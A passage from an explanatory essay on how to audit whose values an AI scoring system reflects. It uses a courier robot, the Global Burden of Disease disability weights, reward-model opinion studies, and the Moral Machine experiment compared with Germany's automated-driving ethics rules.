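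Developers can also deliberately change a model's preferences through further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

### What a facts-only predictor would inherit

A predictor trained on human text has to represent people's values to predict what they will say or do. On the facts-only view, it should represent these values only as judgements attributed to the people who hold them. LawZero's contextualization is meant to ensure this.

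The results from Gemma show how this could fail. An ordinary language model always writes as some character, and that character's preferences can affect the output. A predictor that only returns the probability of a stated claim has no character to play, provided its training removes the habit of writing as one. Skipping post-training probably isn't enough to remove that habit, since Llama's base model already had components that carry a user's opinion into the answer.

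Values might also affect the forecasts themselves. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but its scores for true and false statements also differed, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. This difference may only reflect a helpful assistant's preference for true statements, which would be harmless. But if the same direction represents both "true" and "preferred", a predictor built on such a network might give a claim a higher probability because it is preferred.

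Researchers could test this by shifting a predictor's activations along its preference direction and asking for the chance of an injury on the courier's fast route. They would also need to shift the activations by the same amount in random directions, since any large change might distort the forecast. If the estimated chance of injury fell only with the shift along the preference direction, the predictor's values would be affecting its factual predictions, and the courier might switch to the fast route even though nobody had changed w.

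## How to find out whose values a scoring system reflects

The courier robot's w doesn't show who chose it or why. An auditor can trace the number back to its source, compare the robot's scores with the views of different groups of people, or replace the robot's numbers with another group's and see which decisions change.

### Tracing who chose the numbers

Public health offers an unusually well-documented example. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, in units called disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs):

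DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

A disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (a state as bad as death). The list of weights is therefore a scoring function for short descriptions of a person's health. With a weight of 0.2, five years lived with a condition count as much as one year lost to early death.

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) explains where two generations of these weights came from. A small group of health professionals produced the 1996 weights, which covered 483 consequences of 131 diseases and injuries. The argument for using professionals was that they knew many different conditions and could compare them. They did this partly through "person trade-off", which involves deciding how to divide resources between groups of patients.

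Critics objected that a few experts shouldn't decide this for everyone, so for the 2010 weights the researchers surveyed the public.

| Survey | People | With higher education | Correlation with pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, one rural subdistrict | 2,610 | 4% | 0.75 |
| Indonesia, three provinces | 2,430 | 35% | 0.9 or more |
| Peru, greater Lima | 2,926 | 41% | 0.9 or more |
| Tanzania, Pemba Island | 2,613 | 1% | 0.9 or more |
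| United States, by telephone | 3,323 | 62% | 0.9 or more |
| Web, 167 countries | 16,328 | 93% | 0.9 or more |

Respondents heard or read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. A statistical model then placed the conditions on a scale based on these answers. The model was much like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices.

The correlations are high partly because the pooled results include each survey's own answers. The direct comparison between Tanzania and the web survey is better evidence, because those two samples had the least and the most schooling and their results still correlated at 0.89. Salomon and colleagues conclude that people in very different places largely agree about which conditions are worse, but they acknowledge that the overall pattern could hide disagreement about particular conditions.

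Comparing two living people doesn't show how either condition compares with death. For that, the researchers asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease. Only one version of the web survey included these questions, and it covered 30 conditions. The villagers in Bangladesh helped decide whether deafness is worse than back pain, but they had no say in how many years of either are as bad as a lost year of life. Internet volunteers decided that, and 44 per cent of the web respondents lived in the United States. Salomon and colleagues say they can't tell whether people in different countries would make the same trade-off.

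Later studies have tested or adapted the weights. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* repeats the method in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and notes that researchers still debate how much the agreement between countries means. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, surveyed households in a poor part of Cape Town because they doubted that universal weights represented such communities. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* used a representative Dutch panel to compare conditions, so their order reflects Dutch judgments. It took its anchor, which sets how the conditions compare with death, from the global weights.

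### What the respondents were asked

An auditor needs to know what question people were asked as well as who answered it. The 1996 weights didn't clearly separate health from wellbeing, while the 2010 surveys asked only about health. Salomon and colleagues think this change may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20. A blind person can be otherwise healthy and still face serious difficulties in a city built for people who can see.

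The wording of the descriptions also mattered. Most left out the cause of a condition, but those for drug dependence named it, and Salomon and colleagues suspect that disapproval of drug use raised the weights. Losing one arm has a weight of 0.130, with or without treatment, but losing both arms and receiving treatment has a weight of only 0.044. That difference is hard to accept as anyone's considered view, and more likely comes from how the conditions were described.

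Experts wrote those descriptions. They also reduced 1,160 consequences of disease and injury to 220 health states, so the public scored categories it hadn't chosen. People who think no world model is free of values would start their audit with these choices by the experts.

According to IHME, the institute that coordinates the study, the original version also weighted years of life by age and discounted future years. The value of a year rose until the age of 22 and fell steadily after that. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, for example, a healthy year saved 30 years from now would count for about 41 per cent of one saved today. Neither set of numbers came from the experts' or the public's comparisons of conditions. The study dropped both after long arguments and advice from philosophers, ethicists and economists.

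Without age weights and discounting, DALYs still reflect a value judgement, which is that every year of life counts the same no matter who lives it or when. Some people will reject that too. Deaths still count unequally, because the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study assumed a life expectancy of 86 years at birth for both sexes, so a newborn's death adds far more DALYs than a pensioner's.

Tracing works here because the researchers kept records. But for many of the driving rewards in Knox and colleagues' survey, an engineer set the penalties by changing them until the car drove well. When a network has learned its scores from examples, nobody chose the individual numbers.

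### Comparing a model's opinions with a population's

Even if nobody knows where the scores came from, an auditor can check whose opinions they resemble. Later studies have followed the approach of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). That paper compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and politics.

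The models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. In the same year, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from international surveys and found that models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but researchers still use the method.

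It compares two distributions of answers to each question and averages the result over all the questions:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the distributions ÷ largest possible distance)

When the answers have a natural order, the distance between two distributions is the average number of steps the answers must move along the scale to turn one into the other. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of group A choose the four answers to a question, and group B's percentages are the reverse. Turning A's distribution into B's takes an average of one step out of a possible three, so the groups have an alignment of 0.67 even though they disagree.

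Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied this method to seven reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. To build one, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and train the network to predict their choices with the formula

P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, so whatever the reward model favours can affect everything the language model writes.

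Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a survey question, then used a version of this formula to turn the scores into percentages. In a set of conversations rated by people from many backgrounds, alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The choice of model affected this figure much more than the choice of demographic group did.

Part of that range may have little to do with opinions. For example, two reward models could both rank the four answers in group A's order but score them on different scales, one giving 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 and the other giving 2, 1, 0 and −1.

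| | Alignment with group A | Alignment with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Emphatic model | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The cautious model gets a higher figure with group B than group A does, because its nearly flat distribution is fairly close to that of any divided population. A figure of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that the model mostly agrees with group B. Both models are closer to A than to B, however, so the ranking of the groups is more informative than the figures.

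Elle's rankings of the American groups were fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models' answers were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompting the models to take a particular group's side didn't remove these differences.

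### Scoring every possible answer

A survey covers only the questions that its authors thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tried to avoid this limit by searching all the short answers a reward model could score. They gave ten leading open models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. (A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and these vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.)

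The researchers also compared the reward models with users of EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas taken from Wikipedia. The models scored the same items. The average rank correlation between a model and the users was 0.29, which means that the model and the users put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78 per cent of pairs.

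Some of the differences are just odd. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one had "Sports bra" at the top and another had the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Others are more worrying. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

The models' low scores for Black people may come from a general penalty for mentioning certain groups, rather than from rating the group as bad. The researchers used one of the models to search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens. Answers containing "Jews" scored very badly both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A model that simply rated the group as bad would have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. The researchers think the penalty may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. It is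 still a problem, because a language model trained on these scores could learn to avoid mentioning the groups at all.

An auditor should ask the same question in opposite forms before drawing a conclusion about values, and should also check who is in the comparison group. EloEverything's users, for example, are volunteers and probably not representative of other people, so a model that disagrees with them might agree with most other people.

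### Values that come from the base model

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which developers then train on people's choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the original model remains after this training. They compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, while the Llama version favored forms of "Freedom".

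To test this more widely, they used words that psychologists had classified as about agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did when the question was positive, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to the words, before any training on preferences.

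The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of it took about 100,000 choices, but even that many didn't close the gap between either family and a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team had trained a pair on more than 630,000 choices, and the gap was still large, though that team's method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

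This evidence covers one-word answers and two broad kinds of value, so we can't infer from it how either model would weigh an injury. But it does show that tracing the people who supplied the preferences isn't enough to find out whose values a system reflects. Two courier companies could collect the same ratings from the same residents and still end up with robots that score routes differently, because they started from different base models.

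A high score on a standard test also doesn't show whose values a scoring system reflects. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, the usual benchmark, as well as a wider pool of 27 models, and warns against treating a good score as evidence of social fairness. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the answer that the benchmark's makers marked as better, so a model can do well on it and still favour one group's opinions on questions where people reasonably disagree.

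### Replacing the numbers

A robot's scores may resemble one group's more than another's without the difference mattering. To check, an auditor can replace the robot's scores with the second group's, leave everything else the same and run the robot again.

Suppose three groups of residents treat one injury as equal to 2,000, 6,000 and 20,000 saved minutes. On the courier's usual fast route, where the risk of injury is 1 in 1,000, the fast route scores higher with the first group's value and the slow route scores higher with the other two. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the fast route would score higher for all three groups, because w would have to exceed 50,000 to favor the slow one. If the risk were 1 in 100, the slow route would score higher for all three. A tenfold disagreement about injuries therefore doesn't affect the choice of route on many roads, and residents could limit their debate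 to the roads where it does.

The robot still needs a single w for those roads. Here are five ways to get one from the same three answers.

| Rule | w | Score of fast route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the three groups | 9,333 | −4.3 | slow |
| Average with weights of 90, 5 and 5 per cent | 3,100 | 1.9 | fast |
| Middle group's answer | 6,000 | −1 | slow |
| Middle resident's answer, if the groups are 90, 5 and 5 per cent of the city | 2,000 | 3 | fast |
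| Plain average of what a minute is worth in injuries | 4,186 | 0.8 | fast |

The first two rows differ in whether they count each group or each resident equally. That choice is a value judgement about representation, and no survey of injury prices can settle it. Counting groups equally protects small ones from being ignored, but it gives a resident of a small group far more influence than a resident of a large one.

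The last row treats the groups equally, as the first row does, but averages their answers in a different unit. The first group thinks an injury is worth 2,000 minutes, so a minute is worth 1/2,000 of an injury. Averaging the answers in that form, and then converting the average back into minutes, gives a much lower w and reverses the decision, even though the groups' values haven't changed. A designer who thought she was taking a neutral average would have decided the route by her choice of unit.

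Averages also reward exaggeration. In the second row, the third group makes up 5 per cent of the total but accounts for 1,000 of the 3,100. If its members claimed an injury was worth 60,000 minutes, w would rise to 5,100 and the robot would switch to the slow route. The middle resident's answer wouldn't change, but it doesn't reflect how strongly everyone else feels.

The disability weights are a real example of substitution. The table compares the World Health Organization's 2004 weights, based largely on the 1996 ones, with those from the 2010 surveys.

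| Condition | Older weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |

A health ministry might have enough money to prevent either 1,000 years of blindness or 1,000 years of acute back pain. With the older weights, preventing the blindness averts 600 DALYs and preventing the back pain averts 60. With the newer weights, the figures are about 200 and 270, so the ministry would fund the back pain programme instead. The overall correlation between the old and new weights is 0.70, which may seem reassuring but doesn't reveal this reversal.

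The reversal doesn't prove that the public and the experts have different values, because the question and the descriptions changed along with the people. An auditor who wants to blame or credit a group has to change one thing at a time. Christian and colleagues did this by keeping the preference data fixed and changing only the base model.

### Which designs each method can inspect

The table shows what an auditor would examine in each of the five designs.

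| Design | Tracing | Comparing with people | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts-only predictor with a guardrail | Who wrote H and set the thresholds | Mostly tests the predictor's accuracy | Change H or α and see which answers it withholds |
| Fixed scoring | Who chose each score or rated the training examples | Works if people answer in the same units | Change w and plan again |
| Active inference | Who chose the prior preference and β | Works once the auditor has recovered w | Change the preference and rerun the whole agent |
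| Value learning | Who chose the candidate values and the assumed link to behaviour | Works, but needs repeating as the agent learns | Change whom the agent learns from |
| World model with values in its categories | Who drew up the categories | Misses any distinction that the survey also lacks | Change the categories along with the scores |

A facts-only predictor should match the views of whichever group someone asks it about, so a match shows only that it describes that group's views accurately. Asking "Is this harmful?" without naming a group reveals more. If the answers follow one group's use of "harmful", the guardrail will probably protect people from what that group considers harm.

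With active inference, the auditor has to rerun the whole agent, because the courier robot also values information. At β = 0.001, it takes the fast route with the second group's price of 6,000, and even with the plain average of 9,333, although expected utility alone would select the slow route.

With a value learner, the people it observes matter more than its scores on any given day. If the courier watches only drivers who are paid per parcel, an auditor could replace their trips with those of drivers on a fixed wage and see what the estimate of w converges to. This would test both the choice of drivers and the assumed link between behaviour and values.

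In the earlier example where scratches and injuries share a category, the agent chooses the fast route whichever of the three groups' weights it uses. An auditor who didn't separate the two harms first might conclude that the residents' disagreement made no difference.

### Resemblance is not consent

Suppose an audit finds that the courier's w is 2,000, the same as the first group's figure. Those residents may never have heard of the robot. An engineer could have picked 2,000 because it made training easier, and she could change it tomorrow without telling them. Likewise, nobody asked people in the American South whether they wanted reward models to favour answers like theirs, and the resemblance gives them no control over what the models do.

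Even people who answered a survey didn't agree to any particular use of their answers. Someone who tells an interviewer that a deaf person is healthier than a person with severe back pain hasn't said that hospitals should treat the back pain first. She might think the deaf person has waited longer, or that both have an equal right to treatment.

Survey answers aren't utilities either. If 95 per cent of residents say that avoiding injuries matters more than saving time, that fits a w of 2,000 as well as a w of 20,000. Statistical models can turn many comparisons into a scale, as in the disability surveys, but they infer the size of a difference from how often people agree about it. Nearly everyone would say that a person missing one finger is healthier than a person missing two, so a model given only that comparison would treat a small but obvious difference in health as a large one.

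The largest survey of this kind about self-driving cars shows other obstacles to turning a popular answer into a rule. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) describes an online platform that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. The sample was uneven, since only 130 countries supplied 100 or more responses, according to MIT News. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, according to VICE. The researchers also found three broad clusters of countries with different preferences.

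A year earlier, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, had published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission agreed with the players on one of the three points, partly agreed on another and rejected the third.

| Choice | Moral Machine players | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Save people | Accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people |
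| More people or fewer | Save more | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but offsetting victims against one another is prohibited |
| Young or old | Save the young | Any distinction by age is prohibited |

The commission's ban also covers gender and physical or mental condition. The commission bases the ban on the protection of individuals, which it places above overall benefit. On that view, a majority's preference for saving the young doesn't justify building that preference into cars, because the rule is meant to protect older people too. A car that minimised DALYs would break the rule by swerving towards the person with fewer years left.

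Supporters of the survey could reply that the commission represents even fewer people. It had 14 members, including a member of Daimler's board, Volkswagen's head of research and development, a bishop and the president of Germany's largest motoring club. The rule therefore came from a small panel of experts, much as the 1996 disability weights did.

But the commission published its reasons and its members' names, and a government can adopt, amend or reject its rules through procedures that citizens can challenge. The players' answers have no comparable standing. The game also made players choose between two sets of victims, so they couldn't express the view that a car shouldn't compare people by age at all. Someone who chose to save a child in the game might still vote for the German rule.

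The rule would forbid the courier to use a lower w for a pensioner than for a child. It doesn't set w, so the city council would still have to choose a number and explain to residents how it chose it.
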